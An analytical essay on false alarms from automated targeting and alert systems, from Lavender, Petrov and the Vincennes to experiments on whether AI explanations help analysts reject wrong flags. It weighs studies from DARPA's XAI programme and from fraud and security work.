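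The army has not published the sample behind the 10 percent figure, how its checkers decided who was a militant, or how often officers rejected a name. The number of people who died because of a wrong flag is also unknown. The 3,700 figure is an estimate of how many names on the list were wrong, and Israel did not attack everyone on it.

### Petrov and the USS Vincennes

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that he was right and that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

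Petrov had two reasons to doubt the alarm that did not depend on the satellites. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and ground radar operators reported nothing, though the radar might not yet have been able to detect missiles launched minutes earlier. The base rate also made a false alarm more likely. If the system produced one false alarm a year and the chance of an American attack in any year was one in 1,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Petrov later put his confidence that the alarm was false at no better than even.

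Much of the story rests on Petrov's own recollection. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as genuine. How close the world came to nuclear war that night is therefore uncertain.

The crew of the USS Vincennes also went against their equipment, with the opposite result. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The navy's investigation does not quite support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian. The system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had to work out from this what the aircraft was.

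The ship's crew concluded that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the recorded data showed it climbing. One operator had apparently picked up a military code from another aircraft at the airport the flight had left, which both civilian and military planes used. Another looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it. The captain had only minutes to decide, and the aircraft did not reply to radio warnings.

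The crew's screens showed the correct altitude, but only as a number, so someone had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or diving. The investigation recommended changing the display. The investigators attributed the misreading partly to stress and to the crew's tendency to fit information to the attack they expected. It is harder to explain why several trained people made compatible mistakes at once.

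Petrov compared the computer's warning with another sensor and with what he knew about how an attack would look. On the Vincennes, the crew's expectation of an attack shaped how they read accurate data. A general instruction to trust machines more would have helped the crew, but it could have been disastrous in Petrov's case.

### What a few known cases can prove

The cases can be sorted by whether the automated output was right and what people did with it.

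| | People accepted it | People rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output was wrong** | The analyst and commanders who believed the ship report; reportedly, officers who approved wrong names from Lavender | Petrov; the officials who stopped the boarding |
| **The output was right** | Uneventful uses that seldom become public | The Vincennes crew; reportedly, commanders who bypassed the data warnings before Minab |

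News reports provide examples for three of the four cells but little indication of how many cases belong in each. They rarely cover an analyst who correctly dismisses a flag for a milk tanker, or a commander who heeds a warning and takes a school off a target list. Even wrong flags that lead to deaths may stay hidden if nobody can inspect the site or identify the dead. One school is known to have been among the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, but that isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets were mistakes.

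A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The ship report passed through an analyst and several commanders before anyone caught the error, so having people in the chain of decisions does not guarantee an early check. Petrov and the officials who halted the boarding show that people under pressure do not always follow the machine. These cases do not show how often people follow it, which experiments on automation bias try to measure.

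It is harder to establish why a strike went wrong than to establish that it did. To show that AI caused the deaths in Minab, an investigator would need good reason to think that the strike would not have happened without it. That requires knowing who or what put the school on the day's target list, what the reviewers saw, and how they treated similar entries. Hindsight also distorts the investigation. A warning about old data looks decisive once people know that the building was a school, but a reviewer with a thousand targets may have seen the same warning on hundreds of valid ones.

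People who talk to reporters about these errors often have a stake in what gets blamed. An officer who approved targets may prefer to blame the software, a supplier may prefer to blame the database, and an army accused of war crimes has reason to describe its checks as thorough. Their accounts can still be true, and several agree on important details. But that agreement may not be independent confirmation, because anonymous sources may all have learned of an event from the same internal document.

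Near misses such as the ship report are in some ways more useful than disasters, because investigators can study which check worked as well as which ones failed. They are also easier to keep secret, since nobody dies and there is no wreckage for the public to see. In the ship case, a link from each claim to its source might have exposed the error before any aircraft took off. Minab gives less reason to expect that providing more information with each item would help, because commanders reportedly had the warning they needed and approved the strike anyway.

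## Why might an explanation help an analyst dismiss a false alarm?

Long before the wartime cases of 2026, researchers hoped that software could give analysts a reason to dismiss a false alarm. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, gives an intelligence analyst as its first example of a user. The analyst receives recommendations from a program that searches large amounts of data, and needs to know why the program flagged certain activity for a closer look.

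### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that analysts must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to report as evidence and which to pursue further, and that the algorithms often produce "false alarms that must be pruned". They give the example of a program that labels a photograph as a cat with a probability of 0.93. An explainable version would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. With use, people should also learn when the program tends to succeed or fail. DARPA's programme ran from 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation.

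David Gunning, who managed the programme, met government analysts early on. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, he recalls one whose software recommended items for her to investigate. She had to put her name on any recommendation that went forward, and people would blame her, not the algorithm, if it was a mistake.

An explanation could help this analyst find mistakes before she signs, but it could also just give her a reason to cite afterwards. A plausible reason protects her reputation even when the flag is wrong, so analysts might sincerely welcome explanations that do nothing to reduce errors. DARPA's plan took some account of this, since Gunning and Aha wanted experiments to measure how well people did their tasks and whether they trusted the system at the right times, as well as how satisfied they were.

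### The argument and its premises

The case for explanations runs roughly as follows:

1. The analyst can't fully check every flag.
2. An explanation shows what a flag rests on.
3. The analyst knows relevant things that the model doesn't.
4. The analyst can therefore spot a bad basis quickly and dismiss the flag without a full check.

The analyst in the million-vehicle example can't check everything, but that isn't so in every setting. In the chemical plant experiments, people who had a quick way to check and enough time coped well even when most alarms were false. If opening an image settles the matter in seconds, an explanation is just one more thing to read. An explanation could save more work when the flag depends on an inference, because finding out who drives a truck or owns a phone can take days.

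An explanation may or may not show what a flag is based on, depending on how the software produces the explanation. DARPA sought three approaches. The first was to use models simple enough for people to follow, such as short lists of rules. The second was to alter neural networks so that they learn features people can name, or to train a second network to produce explanations. The third was to vary a model's input many times, without examining its inner workings, and infer from the changes in output what had mattered. DARPA expected a trade-off because the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain.

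With a short list of rules, the analyst can read the actual decision procedure. The other methods mostly produce a separate account of the model, and that account can be wrong. A second network could learn to give reasons that seem fitting to people but don't reflect what the first network used. Language models raise a similar problem when they explain themselves in fluent prose. In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in cybersecurity, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) show cases where such explanations could mislead even a model's designers. They also point out that attackers can use explanations to find a model's weaknesses. In war, an enemy who learned which features the software relies on could build better decoys.

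The claim that analysts know things the model doesn't has weakened. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) takes a list of human strengths from a 2012 paper: perception of images and speech, awareness of culture, creativity and broad background knowledge. Current AI models also recognise images and speech, and they have broader background knowledge than any analyst. The analyst's advantage now comes more from facts the model never received, such as last week's conversation with a local official or a secret report from another agency. Some analysts lack such facts too. The analyst in the Airwars story could not read the dialect, and some security analysts never see the network diagrams they need.

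The argument also holds only if a bad basis for a flag looks different from a good one. If the explanations of false flags look just like those of true flags, the analyst can read every one and still not know which flags to dismiss.

### Six explanations of one flag

Suppose software flags a vehicle beside some farm buildings as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.91. The vehicle is a milk tanker, but the analyst doesn't know that yet. The table shows what six kinds of explanation might look like.

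| | What the analyst sees | What could give the false alarm away |
|---|---|---|
| **Image regions** | A heat map that is brightest over the vehicle's long cylinder | Tankers have cylinders too. |
| **Feature weights** | Length 40%, cylinder 35%, number of axles 25% | Nothing on the list is specific to launchers. |
| **Similar past cases** | The four closest training images: three launchers and a fuel tanker | The fuel tanker is the best match. |
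| **Counterfactual** | "With a ladder at the rear, the score would be 0.40." | An image from another angle shows a ladder. |
| **Confidence** | "Of past flags with similar scores, 8% were correct." | A launcher is unlikely from the outset. |
| **Provenance** | Image from this morning; the label "military site" from a 2019 map | The site has been a dairy since 2022. |

RISE, a method that Boston University researchers developed under DARPA's programme, makes a heat map by hiding different parts of the image and recording how the model's score changes. The map shows which parts affected the score, but not why. It highlights the cylinder whether the model has misidentified it as a missile tube or is responding to any long, round object.

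Feature weights divide the score among measurable properties. They are quick to read, but an analyst may mistake them for facts about launchers when they only describe the model. A weight of 40 percent for length means that this model relied on length, even if length is poor evidence. The launchers in its training images may just have been longer than the other vehicles.

If an explanation shows similar past cases, analysts can compare them with the flagged image themselves. The cases also show what the model has learned from, and an analyst who sees only desert photographs has reason to doubt a flag from a snowy forest. However, the software may choose examples that resemble the flagged vehicle in ways that don't matter.

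A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result, so it gives the analyst something specific to look for. Suppose the software would not have flagged an object as a launcher if the object had a ladder. Looking for a ladder helps the analyst only if launchers rarely have one. If they often do, the counterfactual has only revealed that the software misses launchers with ladders.

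An analyst can learn little or nothing about the model's reasoning from confidence or provenance. The bare score of 0.91 could be as badly calibrated as the scores in the 2021 Air Force test. A record of how often similar flags were correct is much better, if the unit has one. Provenance is the most useful of the six for spotting false alarms caused by old or misread records.

All of these except the confidence record mainly concern a single flag. Nadeem and colleagues call an explanation of one result local and an explanation of the model's general behaviour global. The sailor who reported a false aerial threat needed a global explanation, which would also have helped with every later alert.

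### A dance in a marketplace

Preece and Cerutti describe an imaginary false alarm in a city where coalition forces watch a public market through civilian security cameras. Activity-recognition software detects what looks like violence, and the system fetches recent sound recordings from the market, which contain rhythmic chanting. Together, the movements and chanting suggest a harmless ritual dance specific to the region. In one version, a machine identifies the dance, but in another this takes local cultural knowledge, so the system passes the video and sound to an experienced person.

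They propose an explanation with three layers. Traceability shows which features of the video and sound mattered, such as the apparently violent motions, and links them to what happened inside the model. Justification gives the reason for interpreting those features as a dance. Assurance shows that the system evaluated both harmless and aggressive interpretations, and how uncertain its conclusion is. An engineer looking for a fault might need to open the traceability layer, while a commander with one minute to decide might want only the assurance.

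An explanation of the original flag would have pointed to sudden, forceful movements, which occur in both fights and some dances, so it would not have settled the matter. The chanting distinguished the two, but it was new evidence rather than a reason for the flag. Someone who didn't know the ritual could still have misread the chanting, since angry crowds chant too. The example therefore supports the premise about human knowledge, but it is better evidence for fetching a second source than for explaining the first. It is also only an illustration, and Preece and Cerutti did not test whether layered explanations help anyone.

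### How much a telling sign can save

Suppose software has raised 1,090 flags for launchers, of which 90 are correct and 1,000 mark other vehicles, so precision is about 8 percent. Each flag comes with an explanation, and some explanations suggest that the software raised the flag for a bad reason, for example that it reacted mainly to a type of cylinder that the analyst knows from local dairies. Such explanations accompany 80 percent of the false flags and 5 percent of the true ones. If the analyst discards every flag with such an explanation, 800 false flags and four or five true ones are dropped. About 86 of the roughly 286 remaining flags are correct, so precision rises to 30 percent.

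In general, let T be the number of true flags and F the number of false ones, and let a and b be the shares of true and false flags that show the sign. Then

precision after discarding = T × (1 − a) / (T × (1 − a) + F × (1 − b))

If a and b are equal, the factor (1 − a) cancels out and precision stays where it was. The table compares three signs.

| How often the sign appears | False flags discarded | True flags discarded | Precision afterwards |
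|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of false flags, 5% of true flags | 800 | 4 or 5 | 30% |
| 80% of false flags, 40% of true flags | 800 | 36 | 21% |
| 50% of false flags, 50% of true flags | 500 | 45 | 8% |

The sign in the last row halves the analyst's work, but discarding every second flag unread would do the same. An analyst might not notice this, because each dismissal would come with a reason. The sign in the middle row is also misleading, because precision more than doubles but the analyst loses 40 percent of the launchers.

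Even the best of the three signs is worth using only when time is short. If a missed launcher is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted check, the harm of losing four or five launchers outweighs the benefit of saving 800 checks. Checking all 1,090 flags at two minutes each would take about 36 hours. Five analysts on an eight-hour shift have 40 hours between them, so a unit of that size should check every flag.

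The result changes if only ten analyst-hours are available. Analysts who fully check flags in no particular order would get through 300 and find about 25 launchers. If they instead spend 15 seconds reading each explanation and fully check only the flags without the sign, they would get through about 775 flags and find about 61 launchers. The advantage disappears if each explanation takes more than about 80 seconds to read.

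These numbers hold only if the analysts recognise the sign every time and follow the rule. The rule also may not need a person to apply it. If software can detect the sign, developers can build the rule into the model, and most of those 800 false flags would never reach anyone. An explanation helps only when recognising a bad basis takes knowledge that the developers can't easily give the software, such as which dairy opened last month.

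### When a good explanation supports a bad flag

An explanation can describe the model's reasoning accurately and still make a false alarm more convincing. In cybersecurity, for example, *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) added explanations to KAIROS, a program that looks for intrusions in the records of a computer's activity. KAIROS learns what normally happens on the machine and tries to predict each new event, such as one program starting another or reading a file. The worse its prediction, the more suspicious it rates the event. PROVEX then searches for the few events that contributed most to an alert.

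Dhanuka and Rastogi tried PROVEX on records of a simulated attack from April 2018, in which a web server started a command shell, a program that can run other commands. The explanation identified that step as important, and when they deleted it from the records, the suspicion score fell by 78 percent and the alert disappeared. Deleting an event that PROVEX had rated unimportant changed the score by 3 percent or less. By this test, the explanation was faithful, meaning that it identified what the model had used. Standard explanation methods did not guarantee faithfulness. Slight changes in their starting conditions could lead to a different set of events, because several sets could account for the same alert.

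After the attack, KAIROS also flagged some harmless but rare events, such as unusual activity by a maintenance process. PROVEX correctly reported that these events were unusual. Dhanuka and Rastogi warn that in such a case "the explanation might justify a false positive". But they also argue that an analyst who sees that the flag rests only on an uncommon maintenance event may recognise the model's mistake.

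Which of these happens probably depends on what the analyst already knows. The person who scheduled the maintenance will dismiss the flag at once. Someone who has never worked with that computer reads, correctly, that a program did something rare, which sounds like a reason to investigate. KAIROS flags events because they are unusual, so "this is unusual" fits nearly all of its flags, true and false, like the sign in the last row of the table. An explanation must also include why the event is unusual, or what else was happening at the time, to help separate attacks from maintenance.

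The same could happen with flags on people. An explanation of Christo's risk score would list correct facts about his contacts and movements. That list would look more convincing than a score of seven out of ten alone, even though the same facts would fit the man who delivers bread just as well.

Dhanuka and Rastogi did not run a formal user study, so PROVEX can't show how often explanations expose false alarms and how often they make them more convincing. Such studies are uncommon in the field; Nadeem and colleagues found one in only 14 percent of the cases they reviewed, although most of the work was meant to help users make decisions. Faithfulness scores can't replace user studies, because an explanation can score equally well on a correct flag and a wrong one.

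### What analysts and officials ask for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what British officials want to know about AI in intelligence, using interviews, focus groups and a simulated scenario with senior officials. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Decision-makers were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine their causes. They were also more willing to trust an AI finding if an interpretable, non-AI source supported it.

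These officials wanted a second source, like the sound recording in the market, more than an account of the model's reasoning. They also wanted assurance that somebody had tested the system and found it secure. Hughes and colleagues recommend giving every decision-maker a report they can understand without technical training, with details of the system's performance available on request. The analysts' organisation should remain responsible for evaluating accuracy and error rates. That seems sensible, because ministers can do very little with a technical explanation such as a heat map.

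According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, an earlier CETaS report on analysts found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics, but that how analysts handle a system's output depends heavily on their working context. An analyst may need only a single line during triage but every source when writing a report.

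In a cybersecurity survey reported in *Survey Perspective* (Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2025), security analysts most valued confidence scores and attack attribution, which links an alert to a known attacker, method or past incident. They also wanted to see how much each feature had contributed to the alert and what else might explain it. When shown two mock-up screens, they preferred charts to long texts.

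The survey is weak evidence of how common these wishes are. It received 236 responses, including some written with generative AI. The researchers removed those but don't say how many responses remained. Many respondents had little or no experience with explanation tools, so they were largely saying what they expected to find useful. Two of the researchers also developed PROVEX.

Of the requested features, alternative explanations are best suited to the problem of false alarms. "This could be an attack or scheduled maintenance" shows an analyst what to check next, which a longer list of unusual events does not. Confidence scores would help with triage if they were well calibrated. But people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, and only experiments that include false alarms can show whether it helps people dismiss them.

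### What analysts have to be able to show

American analysts have to justify what they report, whether or not software helped them. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the rules to the mistaken 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. Congress called for standards in 2004, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, first issued them in 2007 in a directive known as ICD 203.

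ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires a report to describe its sources and methods and their quality, including the age of the information. The report must also explain what is uncertain and why, separate information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments, and consider plausible alternatives. The directive also defines words for probability. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent.

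With a precision of 8 percent, an analyst who had no other evidence would have to use the scale's term "very unlikely" when reporting whether the vehicle was a launcher. Discarding the flags with the telling sign would raise precision to 30 percent, but the remaining vehicles would still be "unlikely" to be launchers. The analyst also couldn't turn a model's "91 percent confidence" into "high confidence", because the directive uses "confidence" for the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not for how likely something is.

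Analysts may not follow the written standard closely in practice. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, which the contributor finds restrictive and cumbersome. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to assume that analysts follow a written standard under pressure.

According to McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, a generative AI tool would have to cite source documents that the analyst could look up, and separate facts from characterisations, for an analyst to meet two of the standards. If a surveillance team saw a suspect drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report that before suggesting that the suspect was trying to evade the team. It should also present a plausible alternative, with the assumptions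 behind it and the reason it is less persuasive.

These requirements would help with the kind of false alarm that an accurate list of facts can make worse. If an explanation describes the stop lights and the one-way street, instead of saying only that a suspect "drove evasively", the analyst can consider whether the driver was lost, drunk or late.

A second directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes intelligence personnel responsible for analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to review, challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, for instance with a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. Such a mark might have prompted commanders to examine the report on the Chinese ship before aircraft took off. It is unclear whether the directive applied in that case,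 partly because it mostly exempts free public chatbots and the type of chatbot used is unknown. The rules may also be changing. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the office was working on further policies and standards to speed up the use of AI.

Neither directive requires the software to explain every flag. The analyst must give reasons for the judgment, but can do so without knowing why the software raised the flag. An analyst who confirms a launcher with a second image and a report from the ground has stronger evidence than any heat map could provide.

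The standards also apply to what analysts write, and dismissing a flag at triage usually produces no report. An analyst who accepts a flag needs sources and reasoning, and the attached explanation already contains some. Under time pressure, the analyst could copy it into the report as the justification without using it to look for a mistake.

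## Do explanations in fact help people reject wrong flags?

Experiments can show whether people use explanations to find mistakes or only to justify accepting a flag. They have to measure decisions on correct and wrong flags separately, because overall accuracy also depends on how many of the flags are correct. Suppose analysts accept 70 percent of correct flags and 70 percent of wrong ones, and an explanation raises both rates to 80 percent. If 90 percent of the flags are correct, the analysts' share of right decisions rises from 66 to 74 percent. If only 8 percent are correct, it falls from 33 to 25 percent. In both cases, the analysts accept more of the wrong flags and are no better at telling them from correct ones.

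Researchers also need to compare an explained flag with the same flag unexplained. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which five anaesthetists used past surgical data to judge which patients would run short of oxygen. They did better with an AI system's predictions and explanations than with only their own knowledge. But nobody tested them with the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

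### Searching for soldiers and missing people

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies in which university students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an imperfect automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they were told why it might err. This explanation raised both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

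An explanation like this would help an analyst who had given up on a good system after a few false alarms, but with a poor system it would lead the analyst to accept more mistakes. Some of the intelligence professionals Dorton and Harper interviewed said they trusted a system because they knew why it made errors. The students' behaviour suggests that knowing this can reassure people even when the error rate is too high.

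In May 2023, eight people in Denmark did a task closer to modern flagging. Five worked with the national emergency management agency, and the other three were drone specialists. In an online simulation, five drones searched for a missing person, and each detection produced an alert with a picture that had a red box around the object. The participants could ignore the alert or send colleagues to inspect the spot. In half of the rounds, the alert also listed the type of object detected, a confidence score and the object's colours.

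Participants took just under four seconds per alert with or without explanations. The results for false alerts were mixed. Without explanations, participants seeing six alerts a minute wrongly requested an inspection for an average of 15 percent of the alerts they should have ignored, compared with 4 percent with explanations. At 14 alerts a minute, the figures were 4 percent without explanations and 6 percent with them. The 15 percent comes from six people who each got one alert wrong, so it is very weak evidence that explanations helped.

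Explanations may have done harm when alerts did deserve an inspection. People ignored more of these alerts when they had explanations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have compared the listed colours with the missing person's description and stopped studying the picture. But the pictures also differed between rounds. Average resolution was lowest in the slower round with explanations and highest in the slower round without them.

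All eight participants preferred the alerts with explanations, but most said that the picture and the red box were enough for a confident decision. This may be why the extra information had so little effect.

A much larger body of evidence comes from DARPA's explainable AI programme, whose teams had run studies with about 12,700 people by 2021. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, lists the main lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021. People preferred AI decisions that came with explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

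The finding about wrong answers is the most direct support for using explanations against false alarms. Turek gives no figures for it, so its strength is hard to judge. DARPA had also dropped its plan to test the teams' systems on the same problems, so the lessons combine results from very different tasks. About 10,800 of the participants did the studies without supervision, many of them online.

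In one of the programme's medical studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how software diagnosed a collapsed lung. According to Turek, they could predict the software's answer better than they could identify the condition. An analyst with the same skill might correctly predict that the software would flag a vehicle without knowing whether it was a launcher or a milk tanker.

### Fraud analysts

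Two experiments with professional fraud analysts come closer to real checking work. An online retailer's software gives each purchase a risk score, approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores. Analysts review most of the purchases in between, and each one they review has in effect been flagged. An analyst who declines an honest customer's purchase has accepted a false flag.

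*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment. Three analysts reviewed past purchases, half of them fraudulent. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details and the risk score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that had most affected the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The researchers compared LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods of producing such lists.

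With the score but no explanation, the analysts declined 20 percent of the honest purchases and 25 percent of the fraudulent ones. With explanations, they declined 10 to 13 percent of the honest purchases and 26 to 31 percent of the fraudulent ones, depending on the method. This is the pattern supporters of explanations hope for, with fewer false flags accepted and no true ones lost, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The analysts had also caught more fraud, 36 percent, when they saw neither a score nor an explanation.

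Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment was too artificial. In the retailer's actual review queue, only 15 percent of purchases were fraudulent. They recruited the same three analysts, kept that rate and used 500 purchases for each version of the screen. The analysts could now pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

The most useful addition was two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. If people do equally well with a fake explanation, the content of the real one can't be what helps them.

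| What the analysts saw | Honest purchases declined | Fraudulent purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 18.7% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and risk score | 12.0% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 10.6% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 12.1% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME explanation | 8.0% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
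| Score and random explanation | 10.0% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.5% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

The risk score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down and did not measurably improve their decisions. LIME seems to have helped them reject false flags, since they declined only 8 percent of honest purchases, but they also caught less fraud. In a set of 500 purchases with 75 frauds, which matches the true base rate, adding LIME to the score would prevent about 17 honest purchases from being declined and let about eight more frauds through.

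Random explanations produced almost the same trade-off. The analysts apparently became more reluctant to decline any purchase, as if someone had raised the alert threshold. Explanations would have looked successful in a study that reported results only for legitimate purchases.

However, the analysts felt certain of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 percent with the score alone. They also rated fake explanations much lower than real ones, but being able to tell them apart did not make them better at judging the purchases.

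The share of fraudulent purchases may partly explain why the two experiments disagree. Analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half of the purchases are fraudulent. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance in the second experiment, because approving every purchase would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were with any version of the screen.

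The study had only three analysts, and they saw the versions in a fixed order. The fake explanations came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. But the analysts were experienced, the data was real, and the design could separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. The study is stronger evidence about how professionals check false flags than a larger survey of what analysts say they like would be.

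In interviews afterwards, the analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations had helped them decide where to look. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions and whether the underlying information was accurate. They also suggested rearranging the screen around the most relevant details so they would not have to scan everything.

### Convincing explanations of false security alerts

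Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation*, tested explanations written in sentences. Developers sometimes repair a security hole in shared software without announcing it, so the software's users don't know they need the update. The researchers built one model that flags such repairs and a second that writes a short explanation covering the type of security hole, its cause, how an attacker could use it and what damage would follow.

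Ten students of software security each checked six flagged changes, of which four were security repairs and two were false alarms. Five students saw only the flags, while the other five also saw the explanations. The students with explanations gave 17 correct answers out of 20 on the true flags, compared with 14 in the other group. On the false flags, they gave 6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.

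The times are similarly inconclusive. With explanations, students took an average of 106 seconds on the true flags, compared with 127 seconds without, but they were faster on only two of the four. They were slower on both false flags, averaging 148 seconds instead of 139. Sun and colleagues watched recordings of the students' screens and concluded that the irrelevant explanations had confused the students. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

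A false alarm could be hard to recognise if its explanation is as general as those of true flags. The explanations of three true flags and one false one all gave the same cause, "improper validation of user-supplied input", meaning that the software did not check what users typed in. Two of the five students with explanations rejected that false flag, compared with three in the other group. The explanation of the other false flag gave a more specific cause, and four students with explanations rejected it, compared with two in the other group. This hints that specific explanations are easier to disprove, but the groups were too small to show it.

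Sun and colleagues also report that, in an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people understood an AI's decisions less well with irrelevant explanations than with none. The AI recognised activities in video, which is close to what VIRAT was supposed to do.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Larger experiments with the general public can measure small effects that studies of three or ten people can't. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the people so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

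People with AI advice did better than either the people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not improve results beyond showing the AI's answer with a confidence score. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The benefit of accepting more correct advice and the harm of accepting more wrong advice can cancel out in the average, as in the example of the two systems with different precision.

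This result differs from that of the fraud experiment, where explanations made analysts decline fewer purchases. In both cases, though, explanations changed how readily people said yes without making them better at telling right from wrong. A designer can't assume that the change will be in the safer direction.

One variant in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent excessive agreement with the AI by showing evidence for its two most likely answers, instead of only one, when it was unsure. This is similar to the alternative explanations that security analysts request, but it did not clearly improve the results. Readers shown the words that support each answer still have to decide which words matter more.

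*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no detectable difference.

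The meta-analysis doesn't directly measure whether explanations help people reject false flags. A team can perform worse than the AI alone and still reject more false flags than before, or the reverse. The meta-analysis also combines many kinds of tasks and explanations, so some explanations may work even if the average effect is zero. But if explanations reliably helped in most settings, there should have been a visible benefit across this many experiments.

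It also found, more encouragingly for intelligence work, that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. An analyst studying a flagged image may well be better than low-precision software at judging the vehicle in it, even though the software is far better at searching a million images. The gain could then come from letting the analyst judge the image, with or without an explanation.

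### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did help people reject wrong advice in one setting. They ran five studies, most of them using mazes, with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which exit was correct. People had to solve the maze to check the answer unless they were given an explanation, which let them follow the AI's proposed route and see whether it ran through a wall.

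The explanation made little difference for easy mazes, presumably because people could check the answer without it. For hard mazes, people with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. The advantage depended on how easy the explanation was to use. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. The small bonus in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues had no such effect.

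On this account, people who accept wrong advice may be making a choice about effort. Let c be the time a check takes, w the chance that the flag is wrong as the analyst sees it, and L the cost of accepting a wrong flag, also measured in time. Checking is worthwhile if

c < w × L

Suppose the analyst thinks a flag has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and accepting a wrong one would waste 200 minutes of other people's work. A check is then worth up to 20 minutes of the analyst's time. If it takes an hour, the analyst will skip it. An explanation that shortens the check to 10 minutes changes the decision, but one that shortens it to half an hour doesn't. If the check took only two minutes without an explanation, the analyst would have done it anyway.

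By the same formula, an explanation can backfire. Suppose it shortens the check to 10 minutes but also makes the flag more convincing, so the analyst now thinks there is only a 4 percent chance that the flag is wrong. A check is then worth at most 8 minutes, so the analyst skips it. The same explanation can have both effects, which may be why results differ so much between experiments.

Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. Knowing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. In the maze, anyone can check the answer by following the proposed route. A list of words in a beer review or features of a purchase doesn't prove that the AI's answer is correct. For example, an honest customer can also have an unusual delivery address.

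Most decisions can't be checked as easily as a route through a maze, and Fok and Weld conclude that no method of explanation is likely to help much with them. This seems right for many inferences in intelligence, such as the one about Christo's allegiance. But a translator and a link to the original message about a launch would let the analyst check at least one of the claims behind a flag.

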